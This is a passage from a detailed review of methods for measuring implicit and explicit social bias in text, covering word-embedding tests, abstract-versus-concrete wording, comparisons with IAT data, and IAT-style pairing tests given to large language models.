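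Even the narrower deletion would leave plenty of explicit bias in the corpus. For example, it would keep both sentences of the post "Some Marovians moved in next door. They are filth," because the first has no attribute word and the second has no category word. Such cases must be common, since people usually name a group once and then continue with pronouns, as Beukeboom points out. A sentence that calls Marovians "vermin" would also stay if that word isn't on the list of attribute words. And embeddings can pick up associations that a text only implies, as Durrheim and colleagues note, so the surrounding sentences may preserve much of what the deleted ones stated.

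A change in the score doesn't show that the deleted sentences were explicit either. For race on the English Wikipedia, the narrower deletion removes about 98,000 of 99 million sentences, or 0.1 percent. Even a deletion that small could change the score, since Brunet and colleagues reversed a WEAT score by removing a still smaller share of articles, though they had chosen the most influential ones. But the modified WEAT compares first names, and few of the deleted sentences are likely to contain one. The deletion would therefore affect the score mainly by changing the contexts of words like "love" and "murder". To show that explicitness was responsible, the researchers would have needed to show that deleting an equal number of other sentences containing those words changed the score less, and they report no such comparison.

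The amount of deleted text might explain part of the pattern. Sentences pairing "China" or "America" with an attribute word made up about 5 percent of the Chinese Wikipedia but less than 1 percent of the English one, and deleting them had more effect in Chinese. But the amount of deleted text doesn't explain the results for race, where deletion had more effect in English even though the share of sentences deleted was at least as large in Chinese.

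The modified WEAT also didn't always agree with the implicit sentiment scores, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that the WEAT measures bias towards the exemplars, because it uses exemplar words, while the sentiment score measures bias towards the category. But their implicit sentiment score comes entirely from sentences with exemplar words, so by the same reasoning it would measure bias towards the exemplars too. The disagreement is better read as a failure of convergent validity, the agreement expected between two measures of the same construct. At least one of them doesn't measure implicit bias well, and the paper gives no independent way to tell which.

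### Abstract and concrete wording

Psychologists had earlier suggested finding implicit bias in language by looking at how people describe behaviour instead of whom they describe. In 1997, von Hippel, Sekaquaptewa and Vargas proposed the abstractness of a person's wording as an implicit indicator of prejudice. They argued that how people think about a group can be biased even when what they think about it is not.

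The measure sorts words into five kinds, from the most concrete (1) to the most abstract (5). If a woman strikes a man, a witness could say that she hit him (an action verb, 1), hurt him (a verb that interprets the action, 2), hates him (a verb for a mental state, 3), is aggressive (an adjective, 4) or is a bully (a noun, 5). The most abstract descriptions suggest that she is always like this, while the most concrete describe only what happened. Many studies have found that people describe the good behaviour of their own group and the bad behaviour of other groups more abstractly, a tendency psychologists call linguistic intergroup bias.

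To score a text, a researcher averages the values separately for desirable and undesirable behaviour and subtracts:

$$\text{bias index} = \text{abstraction}_{\text{desirable}} - \text{abstraction}_{\text{undesirable}}$$

If someone writes that a Marovian "carried" a neighbour's shopping (1) and "is dishonest" (4), the index is 1 − 4 = −3, a negative bias. If the same person writes that a fellow countryman "is helpful" (4) and "took" a wallet (1), the index is +3. Each man did one good thing and one bad thing, so the bias is only in the wording.

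This is closer to implicit bias than the sorting rule is. People choose what to report, but they seldom think about whether to use a verb or an adjective. Collins and Boyd (2025), in *Automating the Detection of Linguistic Intergroup Bias Through Computerized Language Analysis*, cite research finding that people show the bias without intention or awareness. They also acknowledge that the wording alone can't show why a writer chose it. The writer may want to make another group look bad, or may find the behaviour unsurprising because it fits a stereotype.

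It is less clear that abstractness measures something separate from explicit bias. In *Modern Racism as a Predictor of the Linguistic Intergroup Bias*, Schnake and Ruscher (1998) confirmed their prediction that European Americans with more prejudice against African Americans would describe stereotypical behaviour more abstractly. This supports abstractness as a sign of prejudice. But psychologists measure modern racism with a questionnaire, so the result also links abstractness to what people are willing to report.

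The other obstacle is the labour of having trained coders classify each text word by word. Collins and Boyd tried to automate this, using 76 short texts from an earlier experiment. Participants in that experiment had read about a member of a fictional group, whose good or bad behaviour was described in abstract words, and had then described him as they would to friends. Two people had coded these descriptions by hand, and their agreement on abstraction was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Collins and Boyd tested eight automated versions, one for each combination of two ways of splitting the text into sentences, two sentiment classifiers and two ways of scoring abstraction.

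The automated scores correlated with the hand-coded ones at between 0.35 and 0.46. Collins and Boyd call them good approximations, which is generous, since even the best version shared only about 21 percent of its variance with the hand coding. The choice of sentiment classifier mattered most. The average index was 0.25 (slightly positive) when coded by hand, between 1.3 and 2 with a classifier called VADER, and between −0.3 and −0.6 with CoreNLP, which Wang, Xue and Greenwald used for English. The 2019 method subtracts one group's average sentiment from another's, so a constant error would largely cancel out, but not if the classifier misjudges some topics more than others.

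CoreNLP did reproduce the general effect of which version participants had read. However, the human coders found a clear difference between descriptions of good and bad behaviour only among participants who had read the favourable version, while the programs found one only among those who had read the unfavourable version.

The scoring of nouns may be part of the problem. Human coders give 5 to a noun that labels a person, such as "bully". The version that Collins and Boyd recommend counts every noun, including names. "Ann hit Tom" has one action verb and two names, so it would score (1 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 3.7, instead of the 1 it would get by hand. In other versions, some averages for undesirable behaviour are below 1, the lowest point on the scale, which suggests that texts with nothing to score counted as zero. The index would then partly reflect whether someone mentioned any undesirable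 behaviour.

Beukeboom objects more broadly that programs that count types of words ignore context. "He runs to work" describes an action, but "He is a person who runs from responsibility" uses the same verb to describe a character trait. Adding "always" to "The girl helped her mother" turns one event into a habit without changing the verb. Such constructions are common in ordinary writing, including the kind of biographies that *Linguistic Bias in Collaboratively Produced Biographies* searched for abstract and subjective language. The texts in the 2025 study were unusually simple because everyone was describing the same fictional person.

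That study also shows only how well programs imitate human coders. The experiment created the bias by giving people a slanted text about a group that doesn't exist, so participants had no long-standing attitude that an IAT or a survey could have confirmed. Still, abstractness, unlike the sorting rule, lets researchers compare two descriptions of the same act. If people who report liking two groups equally consistently call one group's members thieves and say that the other's took something, the difference is unlikely to come from the topic or from an opinion they meant to state.

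## Do embedding scores follow response-time tests more closely than self-reports?

Researchers can also compare embedding scores from the whole text with data from people. Under the mixing argument, an embedding score could be any blend of explicit and implicit bias. But if the scores correlate with mean IAT scores across many topics, and hardly at all with self-reports on those topics, the blend is probably mostly implicit bias.

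Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, made such a comparison using a Project Implicit data set with about 200,000 complete responses to 95 IATs, on topics ranging from dogs and cats to gay and straight people. For each topic, they averaged participants' D scores and their answers to 11 self-report measures. Nine of the measures asked about participants' own attitudes, such as liking, warmth, gut reactions and overall preference, and two asked what they thought other people or their culture felt.

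### A model trained on pleasantness ratings

Bhatia and Walasek first computed the WEAT with word2vec vectors trained on news articles. They left out the division by the standard deviation because it obscured differences between topics. WEAT scores explained 13 percent of the variance in mean D scores, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.36 (the square root of 0.13).

They then tried to improve on the WEAT's short lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. In an earlier study, people had rated 13,915 common words from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant). The WEAT explained 20 percent when half of those words served as the pleasant list and the other half as the unpleasant list.

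Their best method, the Valence Estimation Model, does without lists. It learns a formula that predicts a word's rating from the 300 numbers in its vector:

$$V(\mathbf{w}) = \beta_0 + \boldsymbol{\beta} \cdot \mathbf{w}$$

The same formula then predicts a rating for any other word. If it predicted 6.8 for "dogs" and 6.1 for "cats", the topic's score would be 0.7 in favour of dogs. The valence model explained 26 percent of the variance in mean D scores, twice as much as the original WEAT did.

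The model was much worse at predicting the self-reports. Its best result was 13 percent, for people's beliefs about their culture's attitudes. Only two other self-reports, gut reactions and negative thoughts, had a statistically significant relationship with the model after correcting for 11 tests.

Bhatia and Walasek also checked whether the model added anything to self-reports as a predictor of mean D scores. The last two figures in the table are adjusted downwards, because adding predictors raises explained variance even when they are useless:

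| Predictor of mean D scores | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| WEAT with the original IAT words | 13% |
| Valence model | 26% |
| Stated preference | 24% |
| Stated preference and valence model | 41% |
| All 11 self-reports (adjusted) | 26% |
| All 11 self-reports and valence model (adjusted) | 37% |

The increase from 24 to 41 percent is the best evidence against an even blend of explicit and implicit bias. If the text only reflected what people report, adding it to stated preference would hardly have raised the percentage.

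The table also shows that stated preference alone does nearly as well as the model. Bhatia and Walasek correctly conclude that language predicts implicit attitudes better than any single explicit measure, but the difference is two percentage points. Asking people which of two things they prefer could predict the mean IAT score on a new topic about as well as the model does.

The valence model also learned from ratings that people gave when asked, so it is not purely a text measure. Bhatia and Walasek address this by arguing that most of the rated words are uncontroversial, so explicit and implicit reactions to them agree, and that the model then follows the implicit reaction on topics where the two differ. This is plausible. However, they compared only the valence model with the self-reports, so their results don't show whether the WEAT, which Wang, Xue and Greenwald criticised, follows explicit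 or implicit attitudes.

### Estimating the weights

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the weights in the equation score = aE + bI + cN, with stated preference as E and the mean D score as I. The model correlates with mean D scores at 0.51, and stated preference correlates with them at √0.24, or about 0.49. For the two together to explain 41 percent of the variance, the model and stated preference must correlate with each other at about 0.22:

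$$\frac{0.26 + 0.24 - 2 \times 0.51 \times 0.49 \times 0.22}{1 - 0.22^2} \approx 0.41$$

The standard formulas for two overlapping predictors then give the weights, in standard deviations:

$$b = \frac{0.51 - 0.22 \times 0.49}{1 - 0.49^2} \approx 0.53 \qquad a = \frac{0.22 - 0.51 \times 0.49}{1 - 0.49^2} \approx -0.04$$

So among topics with the same mean D score, those with stronger self-reported preferences don't have higher text scores. With so few topics, each weight could be off by about 0.2 either way, but b would still be well above a.

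This is a good argument against the view that the two kinds of bias contribute equally. It doesn't fully answer the 2019 paper, which counts opinions stated in writing as explicit bias, because those opinions can be much stronger than the average survey answer. The two measures together also account for only about a quarter of the variation in the model's scores.

### Three factors

Bhatia and Walasek base their boldest claim on a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for the correlations among many measures. They entered the valence model, the mean D scores and the 11 self-reports, and found three factors that together captured about 91 percent of the variance. The nine measures of personal attitudes formed one factor, the two measures of other people's attitudes formed another, and the valence model and D scores formed the third. They call this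 "unequivocal evidence" that the associations in language uniquely track implicit attitudes.

That conclusion is too strong, because the grouping depends partly on which measures were included. Suppose a school gives its pupils nine arithmetic tests, two spelling tests, a sprint and a long jump. A factor analysis would probably group the sprint with the jump even if they were only moderately related, because neither is more closely related to any of the other tests. Similarly, nine of the 13 measures here were nearly interchangeable ways to ask how people feel about something.

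The D scores were also about as close to stated preference (0.49) as to the valence model (0.51), so they are less separate from personal attitudes than the three factors suggest. Bhatia and Walasek used varimax rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and tends to assign each measure mainly to one of them.

The overlap between self-reports also explains why only the model was statistically significant when they used it and all 11 self-reports to predict D scores. When several predictors carry the same information, their individual contributions are hard to separate, so each can fail to reach significance even if they are useful as a group.

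### Few topics, shared words

The published correlation of 0.51 is based on only 93 topics, so it is imprecise even though 200,000 responses make each topic's average very precise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.65. The share of variance explained could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 42 percent.

The model's correlation with perceived cultural attitudes is 0.36, and the same calculation gives an interval from about 0.17 to 0.53. The two intervals overlap a lot, so the data don't clearly show that the model correlates more strongly with IAT scores than with perceived cultural attitudes. The gap between its correlations with IAT scores and with stated preference is larger and probably isn't due to chance.

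The result also depends heavily on whether the IAT used words or pictures. The model explained 55 percent of the variance for word tests and 12 percent for picture tests. Bhatia and Walasek had to replace the pictures with phrases such as "old people" and "young people". The model then predicted a preference for old people over young people and for Pepsi over Coke, whereas the mean D scores showed a preference for young people and Coke. Bhatia and Walasek suspect that the substitutes were poor, since "coke" can also mean a drug or a fuel. When they used words that participants had suggested for the pictures, the variance explained across all topics rose from 26 to 32 percent.

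Poor substitutes therefore account for part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the model scores the same words that participants sort in a word-based test. Someone who sorts "cockroach" in a test about insects reacts partly to that word, and the model is good at predicting how pleasant a word is. The two may therefore agree more because of the test's vocabulary than because of attitudes to the category. Project Implicit's race test shows people faces, so 12 percent is a better guide to race than 55 percent.

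In *Modelling the IAT*, Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2012) counted how often the words in 16 IATs occurred together in a large body of text, and compared the results with IAT data from 1,825 participants. The correlation was 0.79, but with only 16 tests the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.48 to 0.92. They concluded that the IAT may reflect shallow associations between words rather than deep attitudes. If so, text scores match IAT scores because both measure word associations, and the match is not evidence that either reveals hidden prejudice.

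This can't be the whole explanation, since people also show clear preferences on tests that use faces. Still, researchers often take a match with the IAT as a sign that the text score measures something psychological, when it could also mean that the IAT measures something linguistic.

### Culture as a common cause

An association widespread in a culture could influence both what people write and how fast they sort words. Bhatia and Walasek favour this explanation. Their model predicted IAT scores better on topics where participants reported strong cultural pressure to think a certain way. It also predicted people's beliefs about their culture better than it predicted any other self-report. This fits the cultural explanation better than the other possible reading of the IAT result, that social pressure led people to hide their attitudes.

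This is compatible with Nosek and Hansen's finding that IAT scores were almost unrelated to people's beliefs about their culture. They compared people within each topic, which misses any influence that is the same for everybody. Bhatia and Walasek compared averages across topics, which can reveal a shared influence. For example, if culture adds 0.3 to everyone's D score on one topic and 0.1 on another, the two averages differ by 0.2.

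For the same reason, a correlation across topics doesn't show that text can tell one person's implicit bias from another's. Bhatia and Walasek say that their results don't bear on the IAT as a measure of individual differences. Their model also worked in both halves of the sample when they split it by each of ten demographic variables. This makes the result more robust, but one would also expect it if the model captured associations that most Americans share.

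Charlesworth and Cunningham offer a second reason to suspect a shared culture. They compared the attitudes of about 100,000 English-speaking Americans with embeddings from contemporary English, 200 years of English books, and 53 other languages. The link with implicitly measured attitudes remained strong across the 200 years and in most of the other languages.

Embeddings are strongly linked with implicitly but not explicitly measured attitudes, which supports the view that they resemble IAT scores more than self-reports. But the results for old books and other languages weaken the case that embeddings measure the implicit bias of the people who wrote the text. If English novels from 1830 and present-day journalism in other languages still predict the scores of Americans who took the tests, these texts probably contain associations that many societies share, like a more favourable view of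 love than of money.

The two studies may not be independent, since both include dogs and cats among their topics and may have used the same Project Implicit data. SPSP's press release, *New research finds biases encoded in language across cultures and history*, notes that the evidence is correlational and that the link varied between languages. It also says the result is about AI systems like ChatGPT, although the study's summary refers only to word embeddings.

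*When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* found that embeddings matched surveys about what people are like quite closely, so the two less favourable comparisons above don't show that embeddings fail to reflect self-reports in general.

### Predicting response times word by word

All of these studies compare whole topics. In *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues instead compared word pairs within a single IAT, the one that pairs men and women with career and family. They used data from 802,070 people in the United States and Britain to calculate the mean response time for each pair of words under each sorting rule. They then tested whether the distance between the two words in a language model predicted these times better than a baseline that included word length, word frequency and country.

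Porshnev and colleagues tested 25 models in 675 versions, from simple counts of neighbouring words to large language models. The highest correlation with response times was 0.659, from a version of Meta's language model Llama 2. A much smaller word2vec model, trained on British television subtitles, reached 0.597. But these are the best results from many versions, and in every family of models, fewer than half of the versions significantly improved on the baseline.

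The correlations are also absolute values, so they hide the direction of the relationship. For most models, people took longer to respond when the words were further apart, as expected, but for the large language models and GloVe, they took longer when the words were closer together. The 0.659 correlation therefore comes from a model whose distances predicted response times in the wrong direction. The reversal in GloVe also matters because Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe for their original WEAT results.

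Porshnev and colleagues suggest that names may be part of the reason. People responded faster to first names than to words like "business", and names also had smaller distances in the large language models. Some of the models' success may therefore come from distinguishing names from other words, which has nothing to do with gender. But this would produce the expected relationship, in which smaller distances go with faster responses, so it doesn't explain the reversal.

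The results were nearly identical when the researchers split the participants into two random halves, which rules out chance differences between people as the explanation. But both halves sorted the same words, so a model that happened to suit those words would do well in both. The study also had no self-reports to compare, so it can't show whether embedding scores follow the IAT more closely than they follow self-reports. It does show that distances between words are related to how fast people sort them, though not always in the direction the theory predicts.

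### Neutral words in good and bad company

A text score that matches an IAT score is most informative when self-reports differ from both. Hauser and Schwarz (2022), in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, found such cases among ordinary verbs. People rate "cause" as neutral (5.1 on a scale from 1 to 9), but the words that most often follow it include "death", "problems" and "damage". They also rate "restore" as fairly neutral (5.9), but it usually precedes words like "order", "confidence" and "health".

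Hauser and Schwarz chose four verbs that tend to appear near positive words ("gain", "guarantee", "restore" and "provide") and four that tend to appear near negative words ("cause", "commit", "ease" and "peddle"). They also chose eight control verbs with matching ratings whose neighbouring words did not differ in this way. In a word2vec embedding, the first four verbs were indeed closer to pleasant words and the second four to unpleasant ones.

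To measure automatic reactions, they used evaluative priming, in which a word appears briefly before something that participants must judge. If the word has pleasant associations, people are quicker to recognise the next thing as good. In one experiment, 89 students saw a verb for 200 milliseconds and then sorted a picture, such as a kitten or a cockroach, as positive or negative. The table gives their mean response times in milliseconds:

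| Verb shown first | Negative picture | Positive picture |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rating, bad company | 582 | 613 |
| Neutral rating, good company | 628 | 576 |
| Control for bad company | 573 | 592 |
| Control for good company | 586 | 600 |
| Clearly negative | 569 | 615 |
| Clearly positive | 612 | 567 |

Students recognised negative pictures 46 milliseconds faster after a verb that usually appears with negative words than after one that usually appears with positive words. For positive pictures, they were faster after the verbs that usually appear with positive words. These effects were about as large as those of clearly positive and negative verbs, while the control verbs had no reliable effect. In an earlier experiment, 78 students sorted nouns instead of pictures. The verbs that usually appear with positive or negative words again had an effect, but the controls did not.

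The verb "cause" is the clearest case in which text and response times agree while self-reports are neutral. Social desirability can't easily explain the neutral self-reports, since nobody has a reason to hide their feelings about this verb. The result supports the idea that people can pick up automatic associations from the words that appear around a word without adopting a matching opinion.

But the sample of verbs is small, and the ratings came from other people, so some of the students might have reported feelings about the words if asked. Hauser and Schwarz also acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, with people choosing words for certain contexts because of associations they already have. To settle this, researchers would have to change the contexts in which a word appears and then measure the effect.

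The experiments also suggest that both scores might reflect which words tend to appear together. "Ease" presumably appears often near unpleasant words because people ease pain and tension, although easing pain is a good thing. Embeddings have the same weakness, since "Marovians are not filth" can link Marovians with filth even though the sentence denies it. If automatic reactions also depend on which words appear together, a text score and a response-time score could both indicate bias against a group that people write about mainly as victims, even if nobody disliked the group.

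### Readers of two newspapers

If text shapes or reflects implicit attitudes, people who read different texts should differ on the IAT. Lynott, Walsh and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Are You What You Read?* with readers of two British newspapers, the *Guardian*, which is generally sympathetic to immigration, and the *Daily Mail*, which generally opposes it. They searched both newspapers' websites for documents containing words for immigrants together with words like "skilled" or "burden". They then built an immigration IAT from the words that differed most between the newspapers in the expected direction.

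In the final sample of 160 people, *Daily Mail* readers had a mean D score of 0.91, compared with 0.79 for *Guardian* readers. This difference of about 0.31 standard deviations narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). In a comparison planned in advance, limited to people who read their newspaper at least once a week, the difference was 0.43 standard deviations and statistically significant.

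On the main question, about immigration levels, the gap in self-reports was more than three times the gap in IAT scores. *Daily Mail* readers were more likely to say that immigration was too high, by 1.04 standard deviations. They also felt less similar to immigrants, by 0.72 standard deviations, but the two groups hardly differed on whether wealthy countries should take more refugees. A researcher who used text from the two newspapers to guess how their readers differed would have learned more about the readers' self-reported attitudes than about their IAT scores.

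This doesn't contradict the studies of many topics, because a newspaper that takes an open political position is likely to attract readers who share it. Lynott and colleagues accept that readers may choose a newspaper that suits their views, and that reading it may then reinforce those views. The result shows that text-based scores can match implicit attitudes more closely when researchers compare topics, and explicit attitudes more closely when they compare groups of people. The study covered only two newspapers and one topic, so it can't show how often this happens.

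### What "leans towards implicit" can mean

The claim is defensible as one about how topics rank. If the values roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.51 means the valence model would correctly rank two topics by mean D score about 67 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.22, it would correctly rank them by strength of stated preference about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model therefore follows the IAT somewhat more closely than self-reports, but the 67 percent falls to about 61 percent for picture tests, where the model explained 12 percent of the variance.

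A score for one topic can't be read as the amount of implicit bias in a text. The model and the IAT showed opposite preferences between Pepsi and Coke, and most of the variation in the model's scores is unrelated to the IAT. A single score for race is even harder to interpret because Black names are rare in many texts. A high score also doesn't show that writers were unaware of a bias or unable to control it. Even a perfect match with the IAT wouldn't show this, because what the IAT measures is disputed.

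A correlation across 93 topics at one point in time also doesn't show that a later fall in one topic's score reflects weaker automatic associations.

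## Explicit and implicit bias tests given to language models

Unlike word vectors, the large language models behind chatbots can answer questions, so researchers have given them tests based on both surveys and the IAT. In an explicit test, the researcher asks the model to rate a group, or to agree or disagree with a statement about one. In an implicit test, the model pairs names with words, and the researcher infers a bias from the pairs.

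Neither test requires access to the model's vectors, which companies often keep private. Unlike word embeddings, language models usually get alignment training after they have learned from text. This training makes the answers people prefer more likely and openly prejudiced answers less likely. A model might therefore learn what to say about race or gender but keep the associations it picked up from text. It would then resemble a person who reports no racial preference but shows one on the IAT.

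### Pairing names with words

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, introduced a pairing test that several later studies have adopted. The prompt gives the model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half about home and half about the office. The model must write one of the names after each word. The score is:

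$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{home words given to Julia}}{\text{all home words}} + \frac{\text{office words given to Ben}}{\text{all office words}} - 1$$

Suppose there are seven words of each kind, and the model gives Julia three of the home words and Ben five of the office words. The score is 3/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.14, a slight stereotype. A fully stereotypical answer scores 1, the reverse scores −1, and random pairing averages 0. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of words each name received, which would give 0.16 here, but the paper's own worked example divides by seven.)

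GPT-4, then one of the best models, had done well on direct tests of bias. On ambiguous questions, such as which of two unemployed people hadn't worked hard enough, it correctly answered 98 percent of the time that there was not enough information. But on the pairing test, it typically paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black".

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes, using 33,600 prompts. With the main wording, the average score was 0.24, ranging from 0.03 for the smallest Llama 2 model to 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus. The paper reports bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though its supplement lists only 15 as consistent for that wording. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) later found a similar gap in seven models, which showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with transgender people,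 in both English and Spanish.

The supplement makes the race result harder to interpret. GPT-4 scored 0.998 with the words "black" and "white", but −0.003 when Bai and colleagues used family names typical of the two groups. The colour words have many uses unrelated to people, which may account for part of the higher score. Alternatively, names like Johnson and Miller may be too weak a sign of race. Scores also varied between runs. On the test with Arab and Muslim names, GPT-4 scored 0.56 in a pilot, −1 in the main study, and 0.21 and 0.12 with two other wordings.

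Bai and colleagues also checked whether the pairings predicted decisions. In one prompt, GPT-4 paired the words, wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, and then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Across all topics, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high when the pairing score was 1 as when it was 0. However, the model's word pairs were already in the conversation when it made each decision, so part of the relationship could come from consistency with what it had just written. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the pairing test.

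GPT-4's pairing scores also correlate with embedding association (WEAT) scores from a separate OpenAI embedding model. The correlation was 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging the prompts for each stereotype. The two measures therefore match fairly well on which stereotypes are strong, but much less on individual prompts.

In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post about a draft of the paper, Jessica Hullman (2024) argued that the result should not surprise anyone. Alignment training changes how a model responds to the kinds of prompts it covers, but not necessarily to others. Developers also can't simply remove every association with gender or race, because many are accurate or useful. This would explain the gap between the tests without a second, hidden attitude. On this account, a model passes direct tests because they resemble its alignment training,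 and fails the pairing test because few people thought to train it on word lists.

### Model size and alignment training

In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how the gap between explicit and implicit bias develops in language models. They had compared the two kinds of gender bias in 2024, and this paper added race, age and disability. Bo Wang also wrote the 2019 critique of the WEAT with Xue and Greenwald.

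Their implicit test is a sentence with two gaps, such as "___ is good as ___ is bad". The model fills the gaps from a list of ten words, five for each group. An answer counts as stereotypical only if both choices fit the stereotype. For the explicit test, the researchers fill the gaps with the names of the groups and ask how strongly the model agrees, on a five-point scale. Only "agree" and "strongly agree" count as stereotypical. The table gives the range of scores across six models, where 1 means that every answer was stereotypical:

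| Topic | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupation | 0.73–1.00 | 0.00–0.55 |
| Gender and career | 0.48–0.94 | 0.00–0.38 |
| Disability | 0.49–0.91 | 0.00–0.17 |
| Age | 0.45–0.86 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Gender and science | 0.43–0.79 | 0.00–0.14 |
| Race | 0.27–0.46 | 0.00–0.01 |

The gap looks large on every topic, but a score of 0 means different things in the two columns. A model with no bias can score 0 on the explicit test by choosing "neutral" every time, but the implicit test has no neutral answer. A model that picked two different words at random would score 5/10 × 5/9, or about 0.28, on the implicit test. If it picked one word from each group, as the wording of the sentence suggests, and put them in random order, it would score 0.50. All six race scores are below 0.50, so they are not good evidence of a racial stereotype. The occupation scores are far too high to be explained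 by random choice.

Zhao and colleagues then compared Llama models that had not undergone alignment training, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). As the models and their training data grew, explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose. At 405 billion parameters, the explicit score was 0.03 and the implicit score was about 0.72. *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 50 models, also found that newer or larger models were not necessarily less biased on an IAT-style test, and that some scored higher than their predecessors.

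Some of this trend may arise because larger models follow instructions better. A small model that couldn't follow either task and answered at random would score 0.40 on the explicit test, because two of the five options count as stereotypical, and 0.28 on the implicit one. A more capable model could learn to answer "neutral" on the first test and to choose one word from each group on the second. Its scores would move to 0 and 0.50, so explicit bias would appear to fall and implicit bias to rise even if its associations hadn't changed. But better instruction-following can't explain an implicit score of 0.72, so larger models probably reproduce stereotypes more reliably when they have to choose.

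To study alignment, Zhao and colleagues trained two models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on people's preferences between more and less harmful answers. During training, explicit bias fell almost to zero, while implicit bias stayed within a narrow range. This fits Hullman's explanation, since a data set about harmful answers probably contains few exercises in filling in blanks with names.

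Large models less clearly follow the same pattern. The explicit score of 0.03 is for the 405-billion-parameter model before alignment training. The version trained to follow instructions averages 0.21 across the six topics in the paper's own results, but it should score lower if alignment reduces explicit bias.

### Switching on reasoning

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before answering, which developers call reasoning. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested whether reasoning changes the pairing scores. They ran the test from Bai and colleagues on 15 stereotypes, 50 times for each stereotype in each condition.

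They expected scores to fall. People can often pick up the rules of an artificial grammar from examples without being able to state them, and they do worse when they have to explain their reasoning. Earlier research had found a similar effect in language models. If stereotypical pairings also come from automatically learned patterns, reasoning might weaken them and bring the answers closer to those on explicit tests. The table gives the mean scores:

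| Models | Standard | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| All | 0.488 | 0.299 |

Claude provides the best evidence that reasoning can reduce the score, because Apsel and Jones tested the same model with reasoning on and off. The GPT row compares two different models, which may differ in other ways. The Llama row is weak evidence either way, because that model has no reasoning setting. Apsel and Jones told it to think step by step, but the same prompt forbade additional text, so it could not write out the steps. Gemini does have a reasoning setting, but its average hardly changed when they turned it on.

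The effect also depended on the stereotype. When the models paired "Black" and "White" with words about guilt and innocence, the average fell from 0.990 to 0.560. In the skin-tone test, where they paired "dark" and "light" with pleasant and unpleasant words, it stayed at 0.99. Apsel and Jones suggest that the link between race and guilt is a widely recognised stereotype, whereas "dark" and "light" have many ordinary meanings.

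In a second experiment, they replaced the social groups with Hauser and Schwarz's two sets of neutral verbs. Verbs in one set (like "cause") usually appear with negative words, and verbs in the other (like "restore") usually appear with positive words. The models rated the two sets about equally, though with only eight verbs this check could have missed a real difference. Without reasoning, the models tended to pair verbs like "restore" with pleasant words and verbs like "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning didn't significantly change this in any model, and the GPT and Claude scores rose slightly.

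The results suggest that reasoning helps some models apply what alignment training taught them about race and gender. If reasoning weakened every association learned from text, it should also have weakened those with verbs such as "cause", which alignment training doesn't target. Apsel and Jones favour the alignment explanation but didn't examine the models' reasoning, so they can't say whether it guided the answer from the start or corrected a stereotypical first attempt. The association with the verbs was also weak to begin with, and the experiment could easily have missed a drop by half.

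Some of Claude's scores support the idea that it was applying a norm. With reasoning on, its score for gender and power fell from 0.70 to −0.25, meaning it now tended to give the powerful words to women. Its score for body weight fell from −0.13 to −0.72, meaning it gave most of the pleasant words to "fat". Weaker associations would have brought both scores closer to zero, so scores this far below zero look more like an effort to avoid the stereotype.

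But reasoning didn't always help. On the age stereotype, o3 scored 0.75, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4.1. A model can also easily get a low score by splitting the words evenly between the two names, and Apsel and Jones warn that a model that does well on this task may still be biased in other ways.

Instructions can lower the score, as reasoning does. When Bai and colleagues told GPT-4 to treat people from all groups equally, its average score fell from 0.40 to 0.24. A model's pairings can therefore be partly controlled, unlike the automatic responses that the IAT is meant to capture.

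Differences between newer models also make it hard to generalise. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on gender stereotypes about careers and science. It found strong effects in some models and little or none in others. It also criticises earlier versions of the test for not separating whether a model complies with the task from how it responds once it does.

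### Dutch street language and altruism

If the pairing test measures something separate from explicit bias, its scores should be only loosely related to a model's direct ratings. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Straattaal, a form of Dutch that developed among young people in multicultural cities and borrows words from languages such as Sranan and Moroccan Arabic. It measured how strongly participants and models associated Straattaal with people from a migration background.

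Among 83 Dutch speakers, the association was strong on both an IAT (mean D score 0.99) and a rating scale (Straattaal and standard Dutch differed by 45 points out of 100). But the two measures correlated at only 0.19. Seven language models rated Straattaal on the same scale and paired Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names like Mohamed and Thomas. Their pairing scores ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and correlated with their ratings at 0.58. When the pairing prompt named the language varieties and ethnic groups, the correlation was 0.67 (0.73 in a later passage of the paper).

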